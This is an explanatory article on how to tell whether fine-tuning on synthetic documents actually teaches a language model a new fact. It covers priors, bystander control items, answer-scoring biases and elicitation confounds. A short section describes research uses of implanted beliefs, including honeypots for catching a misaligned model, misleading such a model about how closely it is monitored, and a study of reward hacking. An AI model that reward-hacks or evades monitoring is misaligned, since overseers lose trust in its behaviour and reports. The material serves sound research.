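# Prior belief and bystander items in tests of whether fine-tuning teaches a model a new fact

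## What it means to teach a model a fact by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model after its main training, and researchers sometimes use it to teach a model a particular fact. In an invented example, a team writes thousands of short articles reporting that voters in the fictional town of Orsholm turned down a casino in 2025. The team fine-tunes a model on the articles and asks it a hundred questions about the vote, and it gets 90 right. The team then asks the original model the same questions, and it gets 86 right, even though nothing in its training data mentioned Orsholm. Maybe most casino votes in its training data failed, or maybe the wording of the questions gives the answer away. Either way, the score of 90% is very weak evidence that the articles taught the model anything.

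### Fine-tuning, synthetic documents and knowledge editing

A language model is a large set of numbers, its weights, which turn text into a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Fine-tuning repeats the procedure on a smaller, chosen set of texts, often changing only a small add-on set of weights (a LoRA adapter) and leaving the rest frozen. The procedure does not single out the fact, so an update that makes "Orsholm rejected the casino" more probable also raises the probability of newspaper prose, flat assertion, and whatever else the articles have in common. The team wanted something narrower, called knowledge injection, which is a change in the weights that makes a model hold a fact it did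 not hold before.

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) means training a model on many machine-written documents that treat a chosen claim as true. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) start with a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the claim holds, and reduce it to a list of key facts. For each key fact, a language model lists kinds of document that might mention it, sketches ideas for each kind, then writes and revises the documents. The researchers then fine-tune on these documents, typically 40,000 of them, as if they were extra pretraining data. One claim they used was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The recipe in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) has 11 key facts, 75 document types for each fact and 40 ideas for each type, which makes 33,000 ideas.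 In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) add an equal number of ordinary web pages and open every synthetic document with a marker tag. Otherwise the model tends to bring up the implanted fact in reply to unrelated queries, which is a crude case of spillover, a change that training on one fact causes in answers about other things.

Slocum and colleagues use "knowledge editing" broadly, for any method of changing a model's beliefs, including SDF and even plain prompting. In the narrow sense, an algorithm locates the weights that carry one association and overwrites them, without a corpus of documents. Its input is a single line, such as "the optimal temperature for cake baking is", plus the old ending and the new one. These edits did poorly in Slocum and colleagues' tests, but editing researchers have a useful habit of checking what an edit did to facts it was supposed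 to leave alone. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026), for instance, is about which correctly answered facts suffer most when a researcher updates others.

### Belief, prior and bystander

Here, belief means a stable tendency to answer and reason as if a claim were true. Wang and colleagues use much the same definition, and add that it is still uncertain whether language models have beliefs in any richer sense. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as stable. Earlier work reviewed in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) proposed that the answers should stay the same when the question is paraphrased and should fit with what the claim entails. Fine-tuned models can be inconsistent. After Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents stating that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model solved physics problems with the cubic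 law, but recognised the real law when the prompt described both versions and asked which was true. Researchers have therefore built tests of belief depth that cover indirect consequences and pushback as well as direct questions.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that training a model to believe something doesn't establish that it does, because working out what a fine-tuned model believes poses much the same problems as working out what an ordinary one believes. A forum post, *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, suggests a simple check on any proposed test, which is to put the false fact in the prompt of a model that hasn't been fine-tuned on it and see how it scores. If that model scores high, the test is detecting compliance with the prompt.

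Researchers usually measure a model's belief in a claim in one of two ways. They ask a multiple-choice question and read the probability the model assigns to each option, or they sample many answers and calculate the share that affirm the claim, called the belief rate. Papers differ in which answers they count. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put a false fact in the prompt and do not count answers that name the prompt as their source. In one of their experiments, the original model went along with the fact in 30% of answers, but did so without citing the prompt in only 8%.

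The prior is the probability that a particular model gives an answer before the fine-tuning under study. In the Orsholm case, the prior for the correct answer is about 0.86, averaged over the hundred questions. A prior need not reflect evidence about the event and may be only a guess from the question's phrasing. A target item is a question about a fact that the fine-tuning data states, such as "Did Orsholm approve the casino?" A bystander item is a control question about a fact that the data doesn't state, imply or deny. "Did Fellbrook approve its new stadium?" is a bystander item if no article discusses Fellbrook or how such votes generally go. The model's prior on a bystander item is called the bystander prior.

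A confound is another difference between the things being compared that could produce the result by itself. Suppose the articles report the vote but also make the model more willing to answer where it used to hedge. That alone would raise its Orsholm score. The model would also give more answers about Fellbrook, which is how a bystander item can expose the confound.

"Bystander" is a descriptive label rather than a standard term, and "bystander prior" appears to have no established use in the literature. Papers use terms such as control questions, neighbourhood or locality items, and non-target facts; *Editing the Mind of Giants* (2024), a survey of the pitfalls of knowledge editing, uses "non-target knowledge" and a "Neighborhood Score". These terms overlap but don't mean quite the same thing. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*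 (2026), the "preserved neighbors" of an edit to the US president include the country's capital and its currency, which are deliberately close to the edited fact in order to catch leakage. They are also bystander items when the edit is a single line, but with 40,000 documents about a new president, somebody would have to check whether they still were, because many of those documents would probably mention Washington.

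### The causal question

What would this model have answered had the fact been absent from its training data? Nobody can observe that for a model whose training included the fact, so every method puts some other model in its place. What the researcher wants is

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{training with the fact}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{same training without it})$$

and the prior is only an estimate of the second term. In the Orsholm case it gives 90 − 86 = 4 points. But suppose the same articles with the result of the vote cut out would have taken the score to 89, because the model now hedges less. Then the fact itself contributed 1 point. Or suppose the articles dwell on how popular casinos are in the region, and without the result the score would have sunk to 60. Then the fact contributed 30.

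Comparing a model only before and after fine-tuning can mislead. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, fine-tuned copies of the model Qwen3-32B on four sets of documents built from the same 1,625 scenarios. The sets differ in the motive they ascribe to people who use AI chatbots: helping others, exploiting others, getting ahead legitimately, or just finishing the task. (The paper uses "social prior" to mean the expectation about users that such training instils, not a prior as defined above.) In a trust game, the model starts with $10 and decides how much to send to another player, who receives triple the amount and may return some of it. With no record of the other player's past behaviour, the copies trained on helpful users and the copies trained on exploitative users both sent more than the original model did. A before-and-after comparison would therefore suggest that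 reading about exploitative users makes a model more trusting. But the copies trained on exploitative users sent less to people and to chatbot users than the copies trained on helpful ones, as one would expect. The odd result did not appear in a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, whose copies sent an unfamiliar person $3.4 after the helpful documents and $1.1 after the exploitative ones, compared with $2.3 for the original. The original model is thus sometimes a fair baseline and sometimes a bad one, and it is hard to know which without a better comparison.

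For each copy, Kumar and colleagues also use its activations to compare how true the claims in its own documents look with how true the claims in the other three sets look. The other sets' claims are useful for comparison, but they aren't bystander items, because a document that says most users want to help others also denies that most want to exploit them.

The better comparison is usually with a sham-trained model, a copy trained in the same way on the same kind of text but without the target fact. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) does something close to this, subtracting a neutrally trained copy's share of belief-consistent choices from the trained copy's share. Results also vary by chance between training runs. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), five repeats of one SDF run, each on a fresh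 sample from the same pool of documents, ended within 4 percentage points of each other. Those runs used a different model and measured a different behaviour (how often it wrote Python list comprehensions instead of loops), but the entire Orsholm gain was also 4 points.

### Three things a higher score can mean

The evidence that a model has learned a new fact is strongest when its accuracy before fine-tuning was close to zero. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026), six models correctly answered between 3.8% and 6.0% of questions about the facts before fine-tuning, and the paper attributes their correct answers afterward to the injected facts. That seems right for most of any large gain, but training can also improve a model's guesses about facts it never saw. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026)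 reports this on a benchmark of values taken from statutes. Its method corrected the most mistakes, partly by injecting specific facts and partly by improving the model's guesses at held-out values.

Or the model already leaned towards the claim, and training raised its probability from 0.7 to 0.95, say. The documents did change something here, but they didn't take the model from not holding the fact to holding it. Across 24 false claims, Slocum and colleagues found that the probability the model gave the false option before training predicted how well SDF worked, with an r² near 0.6 on most of their measures. Plausible claims may be easier to teach. They may also need less teaching to reach a high score, because the final score includes the probability the model started with, so some of the correlation is presumably just the prior being counted in both measures.

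The remaining possibility is that the model held the belief all along and training made it easier to elicit. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) cites several studies in which models answered questions wrongly despite knowing the right answers. A drop in refusals can also look like a new belief. Wang and colleagues found that their model declined to answer about 50% of open questions about recent events before fine-tuning and about 20% after, typically because it took the event to fall after the end of its training data. If a model with those refusal rates agreed with a claim in 86% of the answers it gave, both before and after, its belief rate over all questions would rise from 43% to 69% with no change in what it believes. Wang and colleagues avoid this by scoring only the questions the model answered. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*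 (2026) also links learning to prior knowledge. On a set of medical terms, the knowledge already latent in the model was the best predictor of which facts it picked up in fine-tuning.

An experiment can partly separate learning new facts from adapting to the task format through its choice of data. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) trains a model on both facts it already knows well and facts it doesn't know. Gains on the well-known facts can only reflect adaptation to the task format, while gains on the unknown facts measure new learning. The paper also holds out other well-known facts from training to measure how much the model forgets.

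### Why users of SDF need to know which one they have

Wang and colleagues list four uses for SDF in safety work. Researchers can build model organisms, which are models deliberately given some trait or belief for study. They can also overwrite dangerous knowledge with harmless falsehoods, set up honeypots (situations in which a misaligned model would give itself away), and mislead a misaligned model about how closely people monitor it. For the last use, Wang and colleagues point out, it may be enough to make the model less sure of its situation. A study of how a belief affects behaviour needs more, because it compares a model that holds the belief with one that doesn't. If the model already held the belief before fine-tuning, both models hold it, and the researcher can't learn anything about its effects from finding no difference between them.

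This matters most when a result is negative. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), the researchers generated about 56,000 documents describing a world in which people had come to see reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in the scoring) as helpful for alignment. They hoped that a model with this belief could learn to reward-hack without becoming broadly misaligned, but it didn't work. Perhaps the belief offers no protection, or perhaps, as the title suggests, the model never held it firmly enough for the experiment to test this.

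Sutradhar and Roger had the opposite problem. They trained a model to treat any fact in a special tag in its prompt as something it knew, and tested it in alignment audits. The preliminary results were negative. They attributed this to their small models, which often acted as if they believed the facts in an ordinary honeypot prompt anyway, so the tag could add little.

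## How an existing belief passes for a learned fact

The faulty inference is short. With F standing for the fact, it goes:

1. The fine-tuning data states F.
2. After fine-tuning, the model asserts F.
3. Therefore the fine-tuning taught the model F.

The missing premise is that the model would not have asserted F if the same training had left F out. Sometimes this is too obvious to state. If the documents give the combination of an invented safe as 40-17-92 and the model then repeats it, the chance of a lucky guess is about one in a million, so the inference is fine. The premise is less secure for the Orsholm casino vote, because there were only two likely results and the model could have guessed the one in the documents.

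Researchers often use a weaker premise instead, that the model didn't assert F before fine-tuning. Testing the original model reveals cases where it could already guess F or where the question gives F away, because it scores high in both. This test doesn't detect cases where training on any similar text would have raised the score, for instance by teaching the model an answer format or a habit of giving one common answer.

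### The claim was plausible to begin with

A model with no information about an event can still guess from how such events usually go. Suppose a team trains a model on 100 claims, and it then affirms 70 of them. Before training, the model would have affirmed 60 of the claims with probability 0.9 each, because they describe typical events, and the other 40 with probability 0.1 each. Its expected score before training was therefore 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 58. The gain is 12 claims, and the 70% score mostly reflects which claims the team chose.

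For one group of claims, Wang and colleagues took real events from after the model's knowledge cutoff (the date at which its training data ends) and wrote a false version of each. A Jeju Air plane crashed at Muan airport in December 2024, killing 179 of the 181 people aboard; in the false version, it landed safely despite a problem with its front landing gear. The singer Liam Payne died after falling from a balcony; in the false version, he had an allergic reaction and survived. The original model had seen none of this news, but it sometimes scored high at picking the false version over the true one. Wang and colleagues think this is probably because they chose noteworthy, surprising events, which made the false versions more plausible than the truth. Most planes, for example, land safely. Anyone who builds a test set by negating the news will probably have the same problem.

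They also tried events from before the cutoff and "egregiously false" facts, such as a law of gravity with the wrong exponent. On their strictest measure, the fine-tuned model's score fell steadily as the claims became less plausible, and they concluded that facts are harder to insert the more they contradict what the model already knows. Their results also suggest that it takes little to get a model to affirm a plausible claim. Describing the false version in the system prompt, without any training, worked at least as well as SDF for the plausible claims, but much worse for the egregious ones.

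### Training opened a route to a stored fact

A model can know a fact and still fail to produce it when asked in a particular way. Suppose a gallery fine-tunes a model on 100 questions and answers about where painters were born, all of which the model had already read in pretraining. The original model tends to reply in rambling sentences, and a scorer looking for a bare place name marks 20 answers right. After fine-tuning, the scorer marks 75 right. If accuracy on painters left out of the training set also rose, from 20% to 70%, then only about 5 of the 55 points gained come from the particular facts in the data.

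*Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* provides a real example. The researchers fine-tuned models only on PopQA trivia questions whose answer was "USA", "soccer" or "actor", then tested them on questions with other answers. Accuracy was 20.1% without fine-tuning and 44.5% after the better of two fine-tuning runs. None of the correct test answers had appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the knowledge must have come from pretraining. Some of the gain may reflect a change in answer format rather than better recall, since the researchers scored answers by exact string match and fine-tuning teaches a model to answer briefly.

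Theory gives a reason to expect this. In *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, Xu and Chen (2025) show that fine-tuning can teach a very simple model to recall facts from pretraining when it sees the question-and-answer format, including facts that the fine-tuning data never mentions. The fine-tuning data has to cover enough of the different ways the pretraining text expressed such facts. Otherwise, the facts may remain stored in the weights, but the model may not be able to recall them when asked.

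*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports the cleanest experiment on the difference between storing and retrieving a fact. The researchers split training into two stages, mostly using a small open model, Pythia-410M, and fictional pairs of countries and capitals. In the first stage, one copy was trained on 1,000 facts written only as statements ("The capital of A is B."). Another copy was trained on the same facts written as statements and in four other forms, including a question and "Capital of A: B." In the second stage, both copies received identical training on 1,000 new facts, all written as statements. The researchers then asked both copies for 300 of the new capitals in eight ways, seven of which had appeared in neither stage. The table gives the share of capitals that each copy produced exactly for six of the eight ways of asking.

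| Request | Copy trained first on statements only | Copy trained first on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| I know that the capital of X is | 0.987 | 0.998 |
| X's capital is | 0.039 | 0.165 |
| X capital: | 0.000 | 0.227 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.000 | 0.977 |
| The capital of X: | 0.024 | 0.993 |

Anyone who tested only with the list form, "- Capital of X:", would conclude that one copy had learned almost every capital and the other had learned none. But both copies had the same training on these capitals and did equally well when asked in the form they were trained on. Making the second stage four times longer left the first copy's list score at 0.000. The first stage didn't even have to teach anything true. When Jang and colleagues used it to pair every country with some other country's capital, the list score on the new facts was still 0.639, and when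 they used currencies instead of capitals it was 0.900. (They did not match the amount of text across these runs, so the differences from 0.977 are hard to interpret.)

They also showed that the failing copy held the facts. They replaced its context state, their term for the internal activation just before the answer, from a list request with one from a statement request. This raised accuracy from 0.000 to 0.963 without changing any weights. A context state from a request about a different country worked almost as well, at 0.951, so the transplanted activation can't have supplied the answer.

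In these experiments the model was trained on the request forms before the facts. The worry about fine-tuning mainly concerns the reverse order, where the model already stores the facts and learns the format later, and the PopQA result is more direct evidence for that. Still, Jang and colleagues show that a model can score zero on one form of question even when it has stored the fact almost perfectly. A low score before fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the model lacked the fact, at least if the researchers asked in only one way. The effect was smaller in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which scored 0.603 on the list form without any intervention, and Jang and colleagues caution that larger or instruction-tuned models may behave differently.

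Some researchers hold the more general view that supervised fine-tuning mostly brings out what a model learned in pretraining. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls this the Surface Alignment Hypothesis and cites, among other evidence, the finding that about 1,000 examples can be enough to align a model. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites work that supports the same view, along with reports that models are slow to learn facts that are truly new to them. In other words, models learn a format from fine-tuning more easily than they learn new facts. These findings don't transfer straightforwardly to SDF, because 1,000 examples of how an assistant should reply are very different from 40,000 documents asserting a single claim.

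### The question gives the answer away

Wang and colleagues used four measures of belief, which differ in how much help the model gets from the question:

- MCQ Knowledge is a multiple-choice question with four options, scored by whether the model picks the one that fits the inserted claim. The true answer may not be among the options.
- MCQ Distinguish is a multiple-choice question in which one option states the true version and another states the false one.
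- Open-Ended Belief is an open question on the topic. A second language model judges whether the reply fits the false version or the true one better.
- Generative Distinguish describes both versions to the model and asks it to reason about which is more likely to be true. This is the strictest of the four.

A multiple-choice question can overstate how much a model learned from fine-tuning if it leaves out the answer the model already believes. For example, if a question asks for the best oven temperature for a cake and offers only 450, 500, 550 and 600°F, a model that firmly believes in 350°F has to choose something else. It might pick 450°F as the least bad option perhaps 70% of the time. After training on documents that recommend 450°F, it might pick that option 95% of the time. Most of that final score was present before training, even though the original model never thought 450°F was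 right. If the question also offers 350°F, the original model might pick 450°F only 3% of the time, and nearly all of the final score would then be a gain.

On MCQ Knowledge, Wang and colleagues' original models scored above the 25% expected from random guessing. They note that a model can sometimes guess the intended option from the context or phrasing. Someone who later replicated the method read the baseline off their chart as about 50%, even for the egregiously false facts. The replication used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and the false claim that honey spoils quickly, and almost all its baselines were 0%. After three training passes over 10,000 documents, scores on the four measures ranged from 48% to 78%. This suggests that a high baseline on MCQ Knowledge comes from the particular claim and questions rather than the method, though the replication tested only one claim, with about 50 questions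 per measure.

Offering the true answer alongside the false one does not help when the false one is more plausible. The high baselines for claims like those about Jeju Air and Liam Payne were on MCQ Distinguish, where the model saw both versions and preferred the false one. Multiple-choice answers also depend heavily on the rest of the prompt. When Wang and colleagues described the true version in the fine-tuned models' system prompt, the answers on MCQ Distinguish flipped to the truth, while scores on the two free-response measures fell much less.

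None of the four measures can distinguish belief from pretending. In the replication, the original model scored 100% on all of them when the system prompt told it to pretend that the claim was true. Fine-tuned models get no such instruction, but thousands of documents about the same odd claim could conceivably act as a hint to pretend. Slocum and colleagues concluded from their tests of belief depth that models often, but not always, believe what SDF implants.

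### One answer for every subject

A model asked for a stranger's occupation can say "actor" without using the name. If the fine-tuning data contains many actors, this will look like learning. In the PopQA experiment, the training set had only one answer for each of three question types, so a model could score 100% on the training questions by learning those three answers and ignoring the names of the people and companies. The researchers therefore tested on questions with other answers.

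They mainly wanted to know when fine-tuning encourages the habit. They built two training sets with the same three answers, one about well-known subjects such as Chrysler and the other about obscure ones. Accuracy on the test questions was 44.5% after training on the well-known subjects and 37.4% after training on the obscure ones. Their 2024 explanation was that a model trained on facts it barely knows learns to rely on the type of question and neglect the subject.

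They worked this out for a transformer with a single layer, where a question consists of a subject token *s* and a token for the type of question. The model's output is a mixture of what its weights associate with each token, in proportion to the attention that each receives. The strength with which the weights link the subject to its correct answer *a* is the fact's salience,

$$S = \phi(a)^\top W_V\,\phi(s)$$

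where $\phi$ turns a token into a vector and $W_V$ is the matrix in which the model stores its associations. To see how this plays out, suppose that the name of an obscure botanist favours "botanist" over "actor" by 2 points, while the question type favours "actor" by 1 point. With attention split evenly, "botanist" wins by 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If the name gets only a quarter of the attention, the sum is 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.25, and the model says "actor". A famous botanist, whose name favours the right answer by 6 points, survives the same shift with a margin of 0.75.

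Training moves attention towards whichever token was more useful for predicting the answer. For an obscure subject, that is usually the token for the question type. All questions of that type share this token, so each such update draws attention away from every subject, including subjects absent from the training data. The obscure botanist's occupation is still in the weights, but the model no longer outputs it.

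Later research has supported the general pattern better than the explanation. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), as the share of unknown facts in the training data rose, the model paid less attention to the key names in a question and made more factual errors. Penalizing changes in attention reduced the errors, which suggests that attention was at least part of the cause. But *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that attention scores stayed very stable while a model was fine-tuned on new individuals, and concludes that changes in attention had little to do with the loss of older knowledge, which happened within about a hundred training steps. Fine-tuning on rare individuals who had appeared in pretraining did not cause this loss. That doesn't necessarily contradict the PopQA experiment, where training on obscure subjects gave worse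 results than training on well-known ones but better results than no fine-tuning.

Whether attention is the cause matters little when testing if a model learned a fact. If thousands of articles about Orsholm all report that its voters turned something down, the model may start to output "turned down" for any proposal in any town. It would then answer every question about the Orsholm casino correctly, and only questions about other places would reveal the problem.

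### Whether strengthening a weak belief counts as learning

One reasonable objection is that strengthening a weak belief is also a kind of learning. A student who half remembers a date and then revises until she is sure of it has learned something. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* supports the objection to some extent. It treats learning a fact as a gradual process that can be faster or slower, and argues that fine-tuning works better when it amplifies a weak signal that is already present than when the model has to form the association from scratch. If this is typical, a lot of what people call knowledge injection is the strengthening of weak associations.

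The objection is fair if the claim is about a change in probability. If a model's probability for the trained answer rises from 0.3 to 0.9 while a sham-trained model's stays at 0.3, the documents caused a large change, and it would be unreasonable to say the model learned nothing.

Success with a half-held belief doesn't show that the fact was new to the model, and it is weak evidence that the method can implant new facts. Raising the probability of the trained answer from 0.3 to 0.9 multiplies its odds by 21, while raising it from 0.001 to 0.9 multiplies them by about 9,000. A method that reliably manages the first might fail completely at the second. The same applies to retrieval. If the gallery's fine-tuning makes a model name birthplaces it had stored all along, the training did change its answers, but the gallery can't conclude from this that it can teach the model about a painter discovered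 last week.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a formal framework for what it calls the "teaching-versus-elicitation distinction". In practice, the two are hard to tell apart. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* counts a fact as unknown if the model never gives the right answer under any of several prompts with randomly chosen examples. This is a sensible rule, but a fact could still be in the weights even if none of those prompts elicits it. *The Future of Facts* finds that models start to recall a fact and to recognize it at different points in training. A model could therefore pick the right answer from a list before it can produce it, or the other way round, and whether a fact counts as new would depend on which ability the researchers tested.

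## Measuring what the model believes before training

To measure a model's prior for a claim, a researcher has to choose prompts and decide which continuations count as affirming the claim, because the model assigns probabilities to continuations of prompts rather than storing a single number for each claim. Different choices can give very different priors for the same claim, and therefore very different estimates of how much fine-tuning added.

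### Ways to score an answer

Suppose the Orsholm articles also mention that the town's bridge opened in 1913. Before fine-tuning, the model assigns a probability of 40% to 1912 and 35% to 1913, and spreads the remaining 25% thinly over other years.

The simplest score is exact match. The researcher takes one answer from the model, usually by greedy decoding (picking the most probable token at each step), and marks it right only if it matches the reference answer exactly. Here the model answers 1912 instead of 1913 and scores zero. If training then raises the probability of 1913 to 41% and lowers that of 1912 to 34%, the score on this question goes from 0 to 100%, and the researcher can't tell from either score how close the model was to answering 1913 before training.

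Exact match also depends on how the model phrases its reply. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) examined eight replies from one model that their strict scorer had marked wrong, and three gave the right answer in a full sentence. In another check, 19 of 60 plain-text replies from a Qwen model could not be graded.

Repeated sampling recovers some of what greedy decoding throws away. The researcher draws many answers at random according to the model's probabilities, and the belief rate for 1913 comes out near 35%. The sampling temperature can distort this. At temperature $T$, a one-token answer with probability $p$ appears with a frequency proportional to $p^{1/T}$, and researchers often set $T$ below 1 to get more coherent text. Suppose an answer has a probability of 10% and its only rival has 90%. At $T = 0.5$, the model gives the less likely answer in only

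$$\frac{0.1^2}{0.1^2 + 0.9^2} \approx 1.2\%$$

of samples. Low-temperature sampling can therefore make a weak prior look like no prior at all.

A researcher with access to the model's probabilities doesn't need to have it generate an answer. They append a candidate answer to the question, read off the probability the model gives each of its tokens, and do the same for some distractors, which are wrong answers of the same kind. This can detect a leaning towards 1913 even if the model never generates that answer. But the result depends on which distractors are used. If the model gives 1913 a higher probability than 1871 and 1950 but a lower one than 1912, then 1913 will rank first unless 1912 is included.

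Longer answers tend to have lower total probabilities, so researchers often average the log-probability over the tokens of the answer $a$ to the question $q$:

$$\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{t} \log p(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})$$

Averaging log-probability over tokens also introduces a bias, because it can favor a longer answer whose later tokens are easy to predict. For example, a one-token answer might have probability 0.10, while a four-token answer has probability 0.01 for its first token and 0.9 for each of the other three. The model is about 14 times as likely to produce the short answer (0.10 against 0.0073), but the long answer has the higher average log-probability (−1.23 against −2.30).

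When the prompt lists the answer options, their order also affects which one the model picks. Dutta and colleagues gave models the same four options in four orders, after each model had accepted a false answer in conversation. A DeepSeek model picked the right option in 2 of 18 cases when that option came first and in 13 of 18 when it came last.

### The OpenStreetMap diagnostic

Zheng, Warichet and colleagues (2026), in *Learning New Facts with QLoRA*, measured exact match and log-probabilities on the same questions. (QLoRA is a version of LoRA that uses less memory.) They wanted to teach a small model, Qwen3-4B, facts it couldn't already know, so they took facts about 14 small cities from OpenStreetMap, an open map database, and replaced the names of cities, places and roads with codes like POI-TRAIN-001425. The facts included a place's type, the road nearest to it, and the length of a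 road.

Before any fine-tuning, the researchers tested the model on the 1,938 training questions and on 900 reworded test questions about the same facts, using both the real names and the codes. They compared the right answer to each question with five distractors, which they drew from the right answers to other questions and matched by type of answer and type of fact where possible. The preference score is the share of comparisons in which the right answer had a higher average log-probability than the distractor, and the margin is the mean difference between the two averages.

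| Questions | Names | Exact match | Preference for right answer | Margin per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Real | 8.10% | 71.23% | 3.87 |
| Training | Codes | 2.43% | 58.46% | 0.26 |
| Paraphrased | Real | 15.67% | 68.98% | 4.02 |
| Paraphrased | Codes | 9.89% | 59.33% | 0.84 |

On the training facts, replacing real names with codes cut exact match from 8.10% to 2.43% and preference for the right answer from 71.23% to 58.46%. The real names clearly helped, but the model didn't necessarily know anything about these cities. For instance, many schools have "school" in their name, which is enough to answer a question about what kind of place they are.

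The margin fell more steeply. If the logarithms are natural, a margin of 3.87 means the right answer is about 48 times as probable per token as the distractor, while a margin of 0.26 means it is 1.3 times as probable. Some of this fall is probably caused by averaging. Two codes of the same type begin with the same characters, which add little or nothing to the difference between them but still count as tokens in the average. The preference score is less affected, because it depends only on which answer scored higher.

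With codes, the preference score should have been about 50% if the model had nothing to go on. Zheng and colleagues attribute the excess over 50% to weak biases from the structure of the questions and the types of answer. Suppose, for example, that 70% of the coded places are restaurants and 30% are schools, and that the distractor always differs from the right answer. Then "restaurant" is the right answer in 70% of the comparisons and the distractor in the other 30%, so a model that always favours "restaurant" scores 70% without knowing anything about a particular place.

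The questions that list four options, which make up 14.3% of the training set, may also contribute. They contain the right answer but usually not a distractor borrowed from another question, and language models tend to favour text that appears in the prompt. If the model always preferred the listed answer on these questions and was at chance on the rest, its preference score would be 0.143 × 100 + 0.857 × 50 ≈ 57%. That is close to the measured 58%, but it doesn't show that the listed options were the cause. Preference scores after fine-tuning should still be compared with 58%, because comparing them with 50% would attribute the existing bias to training.

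It may seem odd that the model did better on the paraphrased questions than on the training questions. Part of the reason is that guessing pays better on them. Each set has 120 yes/no questions, but these are 6.2% of the training set and 13.3% of the smaller paraphrased set. Zheng and colleagues count chance accuracy as 50% on a yes/no question, 25% on a question with four options and zero on an open one, which gives

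$$\frac{0.5 \times 120 + 0.25 \times 278}{1938} = 6.68\% \qquad \frac{0.5 \times 120 + 0.25 \times 133}{900} = 10.36\%$$

for the training and paraphrased sets. With codes, the gap in exact match between the sets was about 7.5 percentage points, and chance accounts for 3.7 of them. The rest may have to do with format. On the coded training questions the model scored 2.43%, well below chance, and ignorance can't explain that, because a model that knew nothing would still guess right 6.68% of the time if it answered in the expected form. Some of the paraphrased questions spell out the form ("Return yes or no"), which may have helped.

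These biases don't undermine the paper's main result. After fine-tuning, exact match on the paraphrased questions was about 76% to 95%, depending on the training method, and a prior of 10% can explain only a small part of those scores. The biases would have mattered a lot if the final score had been 15%.

### Asking in more than one way

All of these scores depend on how the researcher words the question. Jang and colleagues tested a model that named 99.5% of the capitals when asked in one form and none when asked in another. Its prior would appear to be near 1 with the first form and near 0 with the second, no matter how many answers they sampled.

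Dutta and colleagues studied conversational pressure rather than fine-tuning. They tested whether a model abandons a right answer when a user insists on a wrong one, and whether it recovers. They needed facts the model really knew, so they included a question only if the model correctly answered both the original and an independently written paraphrase. Of 1,500 trivia questions, between 1.5% and 20.9% met this requirement, depending on the model.

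A gate like this is good for finding facts that a model knows, but a model can also fail it on facts it partly knows. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each of two wordings correctly, independently of the other, it passes 25% of the time, gets exactly one right 50% of the time, and gets both wrong 25% of the time. To test knowledge injection, a researcher should keep only the facts that the model gets wrong in every wording. Even then, a quarter of these half-known facts would be kept with two wordings, and about 3% with five.

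A flawed question can make a fact the model already knows look new. If a paraphrase asks something different from the original question, for example, a model that knows the fact will fail it. Two of the researchers checked 690 of the items by hand, and only 457 met their standard after corrections. The standard required a correct and stable answer, an unambiguous question, paraphrases that kept the same answer, and distractors that were wrong.

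### Sorting facts by prior

Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, turned repeated questioning into a classification that later papers have used. They wanted to know whether training on unfamiliar facts makes a model worse at using what it already knows, so they first had to find out which facts were unfamiliar. Their method, SliCK, asks each question with ten different prompts, each of which includes a few solved examples. The model gives one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers to each prompt, which makes 170 answers per fact. The fact then goes into one of four categories:

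- HighlyKnown: the greedy answer is right with every prompt.
- MaybeKnown: the greedy answer is right with some prompts.
- WeaklyKnown: the greedy answer is never right, but at least one sampled answer is.
- Unknown: none of the answers is right.

The 1913 bridge example shows why the sampled answers matter. The model gives 1913 a 35% probability but ranks it second, so greedy decoding alone would classify the fact as Unknown. Sampling would almost certainly classify it as WeaklyKnown.

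Gekhman and colleagues also tested whether the model really didn't know the facts they had labeled Unknown. After fine-tuning on other facts, the model still answered very few of the Unknown test questions correctly, which suggests that few of those facts were known but hard to elicit. When they used fewer than ten prompts, they mislabeled more known facts as Unknown.

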